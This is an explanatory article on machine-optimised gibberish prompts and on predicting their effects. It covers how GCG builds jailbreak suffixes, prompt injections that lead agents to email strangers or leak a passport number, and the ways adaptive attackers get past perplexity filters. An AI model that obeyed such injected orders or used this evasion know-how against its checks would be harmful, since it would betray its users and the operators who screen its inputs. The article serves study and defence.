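# Predicting what an unreadable prompt will make a language model do

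## Unreadable prompts and what there is to predict

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, usually a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and the model produces a reply. Automatic search can also find prompts that look like gibberish to a person but still steer the model's output in a direction someone chose in advance. These unreadable prompts are best known from attacks on chatbots, but some are harmless, and the harmless ones show the puzzle more clearly.

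Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took the instruction "Describe the star formation process." and searched for another string that would get the same answers out of Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model of the time. The search returned this:

> Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect

A reader can make out "of stars", and perhaps a misspelt "effect", around a few Cyrillic letters. Yet Vicuna's answers to this string are close to its answers to the original, closer than its answers to an English paraphrase are. The researchers call such a string an "evil twin" because it works like the original but nobody can read it. Could a person or an automatic check have predicted the string's effect without first giving it to the model?

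### How a search ends up with gibberish

Models read text as tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The Llama models, from which Vicuna descends, have a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer d, made of tokens d₁ to dₘ, after a prompt p is therefore a product:

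P(d | p) = P(d₁ | p) × P(d₂ | p, d₁) × … × P(dₘ | p, d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

Anyone with the model's weights can compute this number for any prompt and any answer, so they can hold the answer fixed and vary the prompt.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method behind most of the strings discussed here. GCG starts from filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would raise the probability of a chosen output, and shortlists the best candidates for every position. It then measures the actual effect of a random batch of shortlisted swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process, typically for hundreds of rounds. Zou and colleagues added the string as a suffix to an ordinary request and searched for tokens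 that made the reply likely to begin with "Sure, here is". They reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will mostly carry on.

Nothing in this procedure favours readable text. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) describe the search as minimising −log P(a | q), where a is the wanted answer and q the prompt. A search for prompts that a person might write would minimise −log P(a | q) − log P(q), where the extra term penalises prompts that are improbable as text. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, and only a tiny share of those are English sentences. Without the extra term, the search will therefore almost always find gibberish first, if gibberish can work at all. In an experiment on 371 questions with known answers, Nando Tezoh and colleagues found that GCG's ten-token prompts often made a small Llama model more confident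 of the right answer than the real question did, while being far less fluent.

A version of GCG that included the missing term still produced prompts of poor fluency when it started from random tokens. Melamed and colleagues tried a similar penalty and got fewer strange tokens, but the prompts matched the original instruction less well in about 70 cases out of 100. The *BayesPrompt* experiment did produce readable prompts, with slightly lower confidence, by using a different kind of search that starts from a fluent question and edits it by random sampling.

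The gibberish is a by-product. Nobody wrote a sentence and scrambled it, so there may be no hidden sentence to recover.

### Measuring whether two prompts do the same thing

To say that a twin works like its original, one needs a measure. Melamed and colleagues treat a prompt as a probability distribution over all the answers the model might give, and compare two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions. For an original p and a candidate q,

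KL(p ‖ q) = E[ log P(d | p) − log P(d | q) ],

where E stands for the average over answers d that the model gives to p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and grows as q makes p's answers less likely. In practice the researchers sample some answers to the original and average the difference over those. Only the term with q in it changes from one candidate to the next, so looking for the closest twin amounts to looking for the prompt under which the sampled answers are jointly most probable. GCG can do that.

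They did this for 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with 100 sampled answers to each. They also showed GPT-4 the same answers and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. On the star instruction, GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most people would accept as the same question. Its divergence from the original was 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the garbled string. Over the whole set, GCG runs that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess was about 92 times in 100, while runs that started from arbitrary tokens did so only 54 times in 100.

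KL divergence counts wording, layout and length as well as topic, which is probably why a fair paraphrase scores so badly. It can also understate differences, because the average runs only over the original's answers. A prompt that gave those answers half the time and did something entirely different the other half would score just log 2, about 0.7. Similarly, a prompt that behaved like the original once in about 80 runs and did something else in the rest would score 4.4. The star twin almost certainly behaves like the original more often than that, since small differences in probability add up over a long answer, but confirming this requires reading the answers.

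Melamed and colleagues gave that job to GPT-4. It rated replies to 100 garbled prompts, all of them found on Vicuna-7B, from 1 (does not answer the original instruction) to 3 (answers it faithfully). Some of the results:

| Model that received the garbled prompts | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (the model used in the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
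| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have since been replaced, so the table is not a guide to current systems. Even on the model used for the search, 29 of the 100 twins fell short of full marks. Many twins keep recognisable pieces of the original (the twin of an instruction about aerating soil contains "aerate soil"). This may partly explain why twins transfer to other companies' models, since a capable model may read through the noise as a person reads through typing errors. But the researchers found that the odd-looking tokens also contribute to the effect.

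### Three different predictions

"What will this string do?" can mean at least three things. Did a search produce the string? What behaviour did the person running the search want? Will the string cause that behaviour in this model and this context?

A model's response to an unreadable prompt can be entirely different from the text the prompt was built to produce. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to build 20-token gibberish prompts meant to make Llama-2 and Vicuna models reproduce a preset sentence word for word. Success rates ranged from 81%, for Vicuna-7B on a set of toxic sentences, to 13%, for the larger Llama-2 model on either news headlines or lines from corporate emails. When they built a prompt for a sentence about *Moskva*, an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza, Vicuna wrote about an album called *Moskva* by a different Russian band. When they built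 one for a remark about a man named Eric and his oppressive mortgage, Vicuna produced an article on cleaning services. An analyst who predicted that Vicuna would write the intended sentences would have been nearly right about the album but completely wrong about Eric. Removing or replacing a single token disabled more than 70% of the prompts that did work.

A machine-made string doesn't have to be hostile, as the star twin shows. Whether it matters depends on who is reading it and why.

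*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who wants the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can call tools and so act on what they read. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who is invited to an event. The calendar entry the agent fetches contains garbled tokens wrapped around an order to email a stranger, and the agent sends the email.

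In that example, the instruction itself is in plain English, with 15 garbled tokens on either side. A jailbreak suffix likewise follows a readable request. In such cases a reader can see the prompt's aim and is unsure only of its effect, but a fully garbled prompt hides both.

A user who finds a garbled prompt advertised online as useful needs to know what else it does. In 2024 researchers showed that such a string could make Mistral's LeChat assistant leak personal details from a conversation. The operator of an agent that reads thousands of documents a day may only need to recognise these strings and discard them, whatever their purpose, because ordinary mail seldom contains text produced by an automated search. An auditor who later finds one in the logs has to establish what it was for and whether it worked, but has more time and perhaps access to the model's weights.

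Two rates matter to the operator. The detection rate is the share of harmful or optimised inputs that a check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Because ordinary inputs are so much more common, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 10 documents in 100,000 carry an unreadable prompt, and that a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 ordinary documents.

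A measured detection rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried to evade detection. An adaptive attacker knows which check is in use and designs the input to get past it, for instance by adding the check's score to the quantity the search minimises. A high detection rate on off-the-shelf GCG strings is therefore weak evidence that the check will catch an adaptive attacker's strings.

### From trigger words to current models

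This line of work goes back to *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which searched for short sequences that would push a model towards a chosen prediction when placed in front of any input. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, four words long, made the language model GPT-2 produce racist text. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that only 6 of the 24 possible orderings of those words had this effect.

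In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of search constructively, to find out how much a model had already learned about sentiment without further training. When they added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each film review, RoBERTa told positive reviews from negative ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt they had written by hand. They remark that such prompts are hard to construct by intuition. It is surely no easier to guess from those five words that the prompt is for sorting film reviews.

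Unreadable prompts were a curiosity until 2023, when GCG, a close relative of AutoPrompt, made them a security problem. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones, where they succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Their co-author Matt Fredrikson suggested in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that the models may be picking up correlations in their training data that people are unaware of. The developers soon updated their chatbots to defend against the published strings.

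Pasting an unreadable prompt found on one model into another works much less well now. Hofer and colleagues took injections that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept only those that had worked there. On larger Qwen3 models, these succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts. They succeeded in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These four models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Readable attacks were the bigger threat. A method that has one language model write and refine persuasive orders to another succeeded in 45% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG, and in nearly 5% on GPT-5.

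*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports results for 520 harmful requests, each with its own suffix optimised on the model it attacks. The suffixes raised the rate of harmful compliance from 1.5% to 56.9% on Qwen3-8B, and from 6.5% to 38.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. But *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports a GCG success rate of only 3% to 8% on a group of open models that includes Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Differences in search settings, requests and grading could easily explain this gap, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for GCG's success rate.

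These results give a rough starting point for predicting what an unknown string will do. A GCG string tuned on another model will probably fail on a large commercial model with secret weights. If the model is open, the attacker may have tuned the string on it, so it isn't safe to assume the string will fail.

Recent models also respond to gibberish unrelated to attacks. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) mostly out of digits, punctuation and consonant clusters, and kept whichever scored best. With these, Qwen3.5-27B answered 55% of questions correctly on GPQA, a hard science test, against 41% with the best of seven standard prompts. The gibberish retained a few English words to fix the format of the answer, which may account for some of the gain. When the researchers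 searched for gibberish that would make the model always choose option A, it chose A only 57% of the time. A plain instruction to pick the first answer worked 92% of the time, and readable but irrelevant text almost 100%. Cherepanova and Zou had used gibberish to make older models produce whole sentences, but their method used the models' gradients, while Batorski and colleagues' search used only the model's replies.

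## Scoring how improbable the text is

The check that takes the least compute is to measure how improbable an unreadable prompt is as text, using −log P(q), the term that GCG leaves out of its search. Anyone with a language model can compute it without running the prompt on the target model.

Perplexity is the same quantity averaged over tokens and converted back from a logarithm. For a text x of t tokens,

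PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to each token after the ones before it. Suppose that a text has four tokens and the scoring model gives each of them a probability of 0.001. The natural logarithm of 0.001 is about −6.9, the average over the four is the same, and exp(6.9) is about 1,000. The text is as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 1,000 equally likely tokens.

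Suppose that 20 tokens of this kind follow 80 tokens of probability 0.1. In powers of ten, each improbable token contributes 3 and each ordinary one contributes 1, so the average is (20 × 3 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.4, and the text scores 10 to the power 1.4, or about 25. Without the 20 tokens it would score 10. Plenty of ordinary English scores 25 or more, so the score hardly distinguishes this text from ordinary English, even though the 20 tokens would score 1,000 by themselves.

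Many filters therefore cut the text into short windows, score each one and use the highest score. A ten-token window entirely inside the string scores 1,000, however long the rest of the document is.

### Choosing a model, a window and a threshold

The scoring model can be small. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a defence for search systems that rank candidates with a language model, uses a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It scores the first 1,024 tokens in non-overlapping windows of ten and raises an alarm when any window's score exceeds the threshold. An operator who already serves a large model may not need GPT-2. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that a model already computes token probabilities while it processes its input, so the filter may add almost no computation.

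The scores also depend on where the windows fall. If ten improbable tokens straddle two non-overlapping windows, five in each, and ordinary tokens of probability 0.1 fill the rest, each window scores 100 instead of 1,000. Sliding the window along one token at a time avoids this but produces about ten times as many scores. Window length matters too. A window of one token gives a high score to any rare surname or part number, while a long window dilutes a short improbable string, just as the whole-text average does.

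Longer documents have more windows, so they are more likely to contain an ordinary one that exceeds the threshold. If each ordinary ten-token window had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of its neighbours, a 1,000-token document would have a nearly 10% chance of containing at least one that did. The operator therefore has to measure false positives on whole documents of realistic length.

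To set the threshold, an operator usually scores a sample of ordinary traffic, chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, and picks the score that only that share of the sample exceeds. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) takes its sample from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The sample has to be large, because if none of n ordinary texts exceeds the threshold, the operator can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3/n. With 1,000 texts, that limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 false alarms a day in a system that processes 100,000 documents a day.

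The sample also has to resemble the traffic. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that no single threshold or window length may suit every topic. A threshold set on English correspondence could raise many false alarms once the same agent starts reading source code or messages in other languages. Separate thresholds for different kinds of text would help, but a looser threshold for code would also make it easier to miss an unreadable prompt hidden in the code.

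### Ordinary prompts that score like gibberish

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested the idea in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, soon after GCG appeared. They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests, producing 1,407 prompts. They then used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of these prompts with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets.

Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except some that still ended in the row of exclamation marks GCG starts with. Those scored below 18, because after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict. The researchers left them out because they had not worked as attacks. So a suffix can look meaningless to a person and still be quite probable as text.

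A simple threshold was not enough, because not all ordinary prompts scored below 200. Some scored ten times higher than the GCG prompts. The highest scores came mostly from single words and short phrases from mid-conversation, especially those containing foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or stray symbols. One-word replies such as "Yes" and "Continue" had no valid score, presumably because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

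Alon and Kamfonas compared methods by their F2 score. With P for precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) and R for the detection rate,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. Leaving aside attacks written by people, a threshold of 400 reached an F2 of 87.0% and a threshold of 1,000 reached 91.6%. These look like respectable numbers. But nearly all the GCG prompts scored above 400, so R must have been close to 1 at the lower threshold, and an F2 of 87.0% then implies a precision of only about 60%. The test set held some 360 working attacks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts. On those figures there were roughly 240 false alarms, a false-positive rate of just under 1%, and four alarms in ten were false. An operator's inbox would contain a far smaller share of attacks than this test set did, and a correspondingly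 larger share of false alarms.

The researchers then trained a small classifier made of decision trees on each prompt's perplexity and token count. It reached an F2 of 99.1% and missed 4 of the 359 GCG attacks. Length helps because a suffix attack contains a complete request plus the suffix, which makes it fairly long, while the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity scores are mostly very short.

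That advantage depends on the layout of the attack. The garbled twin of the star instruction is only a few words long, with no readable request attached, so the classifier would probably let it through, as it had learned to do with short, odd, harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas did not test prompts of that kind, but the classifier missed all 23 of the readable, handwritten jailbreaks they tried.

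### Attackers who know about the filter

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in plain English. The filter is therefore designed to pass harmful requests in plain English and flag only less probable text. Each of five open chatbot models computed the perplexity of its own input, once as a whole and once in windows of ten tokens.

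The windowed filter let through no ordinary GCG suffixes on any of the five models, and the whole-text filter let through 1% on one model and none on the other four.

The researchers next tested an adaptive attack by adding low perplexity to the search objective. Almost all of the resulting strings passed the whole-text filter. About 20% passed the windowed filter, but at that point harmful requests succeeded about as often as they did with no suffix. The bypass rate also depended on the string's length relative to the window's. Ten-token windows worked best on average, with bypass rates from 17% to 32% across three string lengths.

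Jain and colleagues thought the perplexity filter resisted attack because the search methods of the time could not satisfy both demands at once. They warned that better methods might arrive quickly, so the filter is not guaranteed to keep working.

Its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts was high even in 2023. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-text filter wrongly flagged about 6% of prompts and the windowed filter about 9%, averaged over the five models. The windowed filter's rate was 2.5% when ChatGLM did the scoring and 16% when Guanaco did. This roughly sixfold difference came from the choice of scoring model alone, since the instructions and the rule for setting the threshold were the same.

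Jain and colleagues considered dropping one query in ten untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to a second defence, such as paraphrasing, instead of refusing them.

### Garbled and readable orders in Gemini's email

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a filter on more uniform traffic. In their setup, a Gemini agent fetches emails for its user, and one email contains an injection meant to make the agent send the user's passport number to the attacker. The researchers generated injections in several ways. Beam Search adds a run of random-looking tokens to the end of the order, while Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write persuasive orders in ordinary prose. The filter scored only the fetched email.

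With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search injections against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those against Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable injections. When the team built the garbled strings on Gemma, a smaller open model, and reused them on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter caught 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Of the window lengths tested, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of the strings with no false alarms, or 90.5% with false alarms on 0.5% of the emails.

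These error rates are much lower than those of Jain and colleagues, probably because the team set the threshold on the same kind of text that the filter had to screen. Jain and colleagues set theirs on short harmful requests and then applied it to instructions of all kinds.

A detection rate of 75% still overstates the protection. Shi and colleagues also tested the filter on Gemini 2.0, this time reporting how often the most successful injection of each kind both got past the filter and worked. The threshold again corresponded to a 1% false-positive rate, and nobody had tuned the injections to evade the filter. The success rate was 97.8% for the best Beam Search injection and 99.8% for the best TAP injection.

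The two results are compatible. The detection rate is an average over all the strings a method produces, but an attacker who can produce many strings needs only one that scores below the threshold. If each string had an independent 25% chance of passing, an attacker with ten strings would have a 94% chance that at least one passed.

Oddly, the team's success rates for these two methods fell to 68.0% for Beam Search and 62.4% for TAP when it ran the search with the filter in place. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give the search a poor signal while remaining just as vulnerable. A low success rate in an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence of safety when strings made without knowledge of the filter succeed more often.

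### Optimised text that is not gibberish

A search can also produce strings fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested one such method, BEAST, on 21 texts that Qwen2.5 models had to classify as spam or not, or as harmless or not. They scored how improbable each text was before and after the attack, using a sliding ten-token window. The highest window score rose in only 2 texts. The average score fell slightly in 12, meaning the attack made them look more normal, and rose in the other 9.

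Even without an attack, the highest-scoring windows in these texts scored between 300,000 and 2.7 million. Any threshold would have to fit inside that natural variation, and Howe and colleagues concluded that a perplexity filter might be useful alongside other defences but was not practical on its own. Twenty-one texts is a small sample, but it is enough to show how badly a threshold chosen in one setting can work in another. A threshold of 1,000 was close to the best choice for Alon and Kamfonas, who scored whole prompts with GPT-2, but it would have flagged all 21 of these texts before any tampering.

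Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) made a much larger measurement in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected 1,012 harmful requests with optimised suffixes from five methods, including GCG, and 1,012 ordinary prompts, half of them from a multilingual question set. They chose the ordinary prompts to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. They scored the prompts with six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, all of them now old.

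One of their measures, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Whole-text perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51, which the matching more or less guarantees. Windowed perplexity still reached 0.77 to 0.91 on the same prompts, which is more informative. Some of the attacks evidently contain short improbable stretches that the average hides. But the best window was one token long for two of the models, ten for three and fifteen for the last, so an operator can't simply copy the window length from another system.

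Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a different way of combining the scores. Their detector reads the text from left to right and computes, at each position t, the entropy of the model's prediction, which is a measure of how unsure the model is about the next token. It subtracts the typical entropy of the operator's own system prompt and divides by the typical spread, which gives a standardised value Zₜ. It then keeps a running total,

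Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In ordinary text the values of Z fluctuate around zero and the total keeps dropping back. An optimised suffix tends to keep the uncertainty raised for many tokens in a row, so the total climbs even if no single window stands out.

In a separate test with Llama-2-7B, the researchers made the ordinary prompts progressively odder while keeping the 724 attacks the same. They retuned both detectors each time.

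| Perplexity of the ordinary prompts | Windowed filter: detection rate | Windowed filter: false-positive rate | Running total: detection rate | Running total: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the fluent attacks | 82% | 37% | 84% | 29% |
| Shifted to twice that level | 80% | 49% | 83% | 20% |
| Shifted to three times that level | 100% | 99% | 84% | 18% |

The absurd-looking last entry for the windowed filter results from the tuning. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise the F1 score, which weighs precision and detection equally. When about half the test prompts are attacks, flagging everything yields an F1 of about 0.67, and no threshold for the windowed filter did much better. The unusual traffic is a deliberate stress test, and both methods would do better on an ordinary English inbox.

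The running total improves detection because it adds up evidence along the text, not because it uses entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with the ordinary log-probabilities from the perplexity formula, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. The method also helps a reviewer find the suffix, since about 80% of its alarms on that model fell inside it, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed filters.

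The running total lost its advantage over the best windowed filter when the researchers tuned the thresholds without one kind of attack and then tested on that kind. They acknowledge that an attacker might design strings to keep the entropy steady, but they did not test this. A false-positive rate of 18% is also far too high for a filter that works alone.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using such a detector to decide which prompts to send to a check that needs more compute. They tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts with Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe requests. Sending it only the prompts with a high running total saved 42% of the calls without reducing overall accuracy. The best windowed filter saved 18%, and whole-text perplexity saved 8 calls in total.

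None of this helps against an attack that was readable from the start. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit of a perplexity filter on about 3,000 readable jailbreak attempts. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 succeeded. The auditors don't consider this a design flaw, because the filter's inventors had already said that it fails on prompts written by people. But it limits what an operator gains from installing such a filter, since Hofer and colleagues found that readable injections worked better than GCG's on the models they attacked.

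### The reply does not enter the formula

Perplexity depends only on P(q), the probability of the prompt, while the prompt's effect depends on P(a | q), the probability of each possible answer given that prompt. P(q) does not determine P(a | q), so two prompts with the same perplexity can have entirely different effects. The garbled request for an account of star formation, a jailbreak suffix, and the strings of digits and consonants that improved Qwen's science answers are all improbable as text. A filter that flags all three does not show which is which.

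A high score also does not show that a string will work. Jain and colleagues optimised their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on other models. The attack succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco and 4% on ChatGLM. The filter flagged at least 99% of the prompts in both cases.

The score is only indirect evidence even of whether a search produced the string. A fluent optimised string can score low, and a line of code or a misspelt phrase in another language can score high. When a high score does point to something deliberate, the purpose may still be legitimate. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* examines odd queries that a model's owner can send to someone else's service to check whether it is running a copy. Perplexity, computed with the small model Llama-3.2-1B, separated 128 of these queries almost perfectly from real users' messages. In that study, the service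 hiding a copied model used the perplexity filter to recognise the owner's queries and refuse to answer them.

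## Finding the tokens that matter

A perplexity score describes only the prompt. To find which parts of the prompt affect the reply, researchers delete, replace or reorder its tokens, run the model on each altered version and compare the replies. If changing one token turns a reply about a bird into a reply about a band, the original token probably led the model to write about a bird.

This method needs the model's output, so someone has to run the string before studying it. The method is therefore much better at explaining an effect than at predicting one. But if the important tokens follow a pattern across hundreds of known strings, a reader can help predict a new string's effect by looking for the same pattern without running it.

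### Deleting tokens one at a time

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained only to continue text. They gave it passages from Wikipedia and recorded its continuations, which were usually about eight tokens long. They then used a variant of GCG to search for ten-token strings that would make the model produce exactly the same continuations, and kept the 208 strings that succeeded. The model always chose the most probable next token, so each string had one fixed output and any change in output was easy to detect.

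To shorten a string, the researchers deleted each token in turn and looked for a version that still gave the same output. They repeated this with the shorter string until no further deletion was possible. A ten-token string takes at most 54 runs.

They could shorten 73% of the strings, and those lost 2.6 tokens on average, so roughly one token in five was unnecessary. This is to be expected when a search fixes the length in advance and has to fill every slot. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained, so some of the strangest-looking material in these strings is padding.

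The amount of padding varies a lot between models. The researchers could shorten 86% of the strings found on Pythia-12B, 60% of those found on three smaller or similar-sized models, and 27% of those found on OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in the study trained to follow instructions. Jailbreak suffixes also seem to contain little padding. *Mask-GCG* (2025) could remove only about 4% to 8% of the tokens in ordinary GCG suffixes.

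### The last token

Removing or replacing the last token almost always destroyed the effect. The model continues from the end of the string, so the last token has to lead into the first word of the output.

Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this by counting how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Most pairs inside the strings never occur there, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the output's first token is about as common as a pair in ordinary text. For example, the model continued a string ending in "habitats" with "for many species of birds and mammals", and one ending in "prompted" with "the United States to enter the war".

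A string's last token is probably the best clue to what a model that simply continues text will write next. It is a weaker clue for chatbots, because the software usually inserts formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the reply, so the string's last token is no longer the last one the model reads. Cherepanova and Zou found a string that made Llama-2 write "Manchester Airport building remains closed after crack appeared in wall at gate". The string ends in "typeof", a programming term that wouldn't lead a reader to expect "Manchester".

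### Keywords and fillers

Deleting a token shows whether it matters but not what it contributes. To learn that, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens in every position of the shortened strings, which took up to 100,000 runs per string.

About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output exactly the same. The mean was 303 substitutes per token but the median was only 15, because a minority of tokens have hundreds or thousands. The researchers call these tokens fillers. Almost any token can serve as a filler, but its position can't be left empty. The tokens with few substitutes are keywords, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Word-like tokens had a median of 9 substitutes, compared with about 74 for digits, symbols and code fragments. After seeing the output, the researchers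 guessed which tokens were important, and their guesses roughly matched the division between keywords and fillers.

One of their strings shows how this works:

> crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively

Pythia continues the string with ", as if they were a single bird." The string seems to have kept all ten tokens, which would mean that deleting any one changes the output.

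The last token, "collectively", leads naturally into a comma and a comparison with a single creature. "Feather" is a keyword. When the researchers replaced it with "bands", the model wrote "as if they were a single band" and the rest of the output stayed the same. Replacing "Several" with an unrelated word, "Accordingly", had no effect, so "Several" behaves more like a filler. "517" is probably a filler too, since numbers are often among the interchangeable tokens. "Chant" may contribute the idea of many voices acting as one, and "panels" and "have" may help to produce the plural "they", but these are guesses until those tokens are replaced too. "Crosses", "Footnote" and "accidentally" have no obvious connection with the output.

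Someone reading this string before running it might well have guessed that the output would involve birds and some kind of group, but probably not that it would be a comparison, or that it wouldn't name the things it compared to a bird.

Another string is easier to read: "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides". The model continues "to sell it to pay off her debts", and a good guesser might have come close to that. Replacing either "creditors" or "Anne" can remove the debts. With an empty pair of brackets in place of "creditors", Anne decides "to take a break from her work and go for a walk". When the researchers left "creditors" alone and replaced "Anne" with "Im", the model wrote "to sell it to a wealthy collector". A token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so a reader can't work out the effect of a string by adding up the meanings of its words.

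The bird and band cases are also tidier than most. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

### Changing the order

The order of the tokens before the last one mattered more than Rakotonirina and colleagues expected. They shuffled each string ten times and compared the new outputs with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. The score was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they kept the last token in place.

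Part of the reason may be that shuffling breaks up words that the model reads as several tokens. The strings also contain small pieces of normal word order. When two neighbouring tokens also occurred together in the Pile, their order in the string was the more common one about 60% of the time. Treating a string as a bag of keywords therefore ignores information that the model uses.

### Ordinary prompts behave in much the same way

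The researchers ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. They could shorten more than 99% of them without changing the output, removing on average 24 of 39 tokens. The shortened passages often looked like a telegram or a list of words. The original passages contained both keywords and fillers. The last token mattered even more than in the optimised strings, and shuffling reduced the BLEU score to 0.02.

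*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that deleting words from clear worked examples until they looked like gibberish sometimes improved models' performance on the task.

So fillers and a dominant last token seem to come from how language models process text in general, and are not signs of an attack or even of a search. If a model gives the same continuation after 60% of a normal passage is removed, it isn't so surprising that an optimisation search can find some other short list of words with the same effect.

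### Measuring each token's influence

Rakotonirina and colleagues mostly asked whether the output stayed the same. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured how far it moved. They defined the influence of token i in a prompt p as

sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ),

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without that token. This is the KL divergence from the evil-twins study, so a score near zero means that deleting the token changes little. The calculation requires one altered prompt per token, which is far cheaper than trying 10,000 substitutes.

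They applied it to prompts found on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that every token in its optimised prompts would be a readable word.

In most prompts, a single token had far more influence than any other. On the story model, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "waved glanced dancers." The twin's full stop scored 16.2, "Bee" scored 2.8 and "dancers" 0.7. "Tom", the only word the twin shares with the original, scored no higher than "dancers", although anyone looking for meaning would pick it first. In the original sentence, "Tom" scored 7.7.

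A token with a low score may still matter. If two names in a string both make the model write about a child, deleting either one may change little because the other is still there. Testing for this would mean deleting tokens in pairs, and a 20-token string has 190 pairs.

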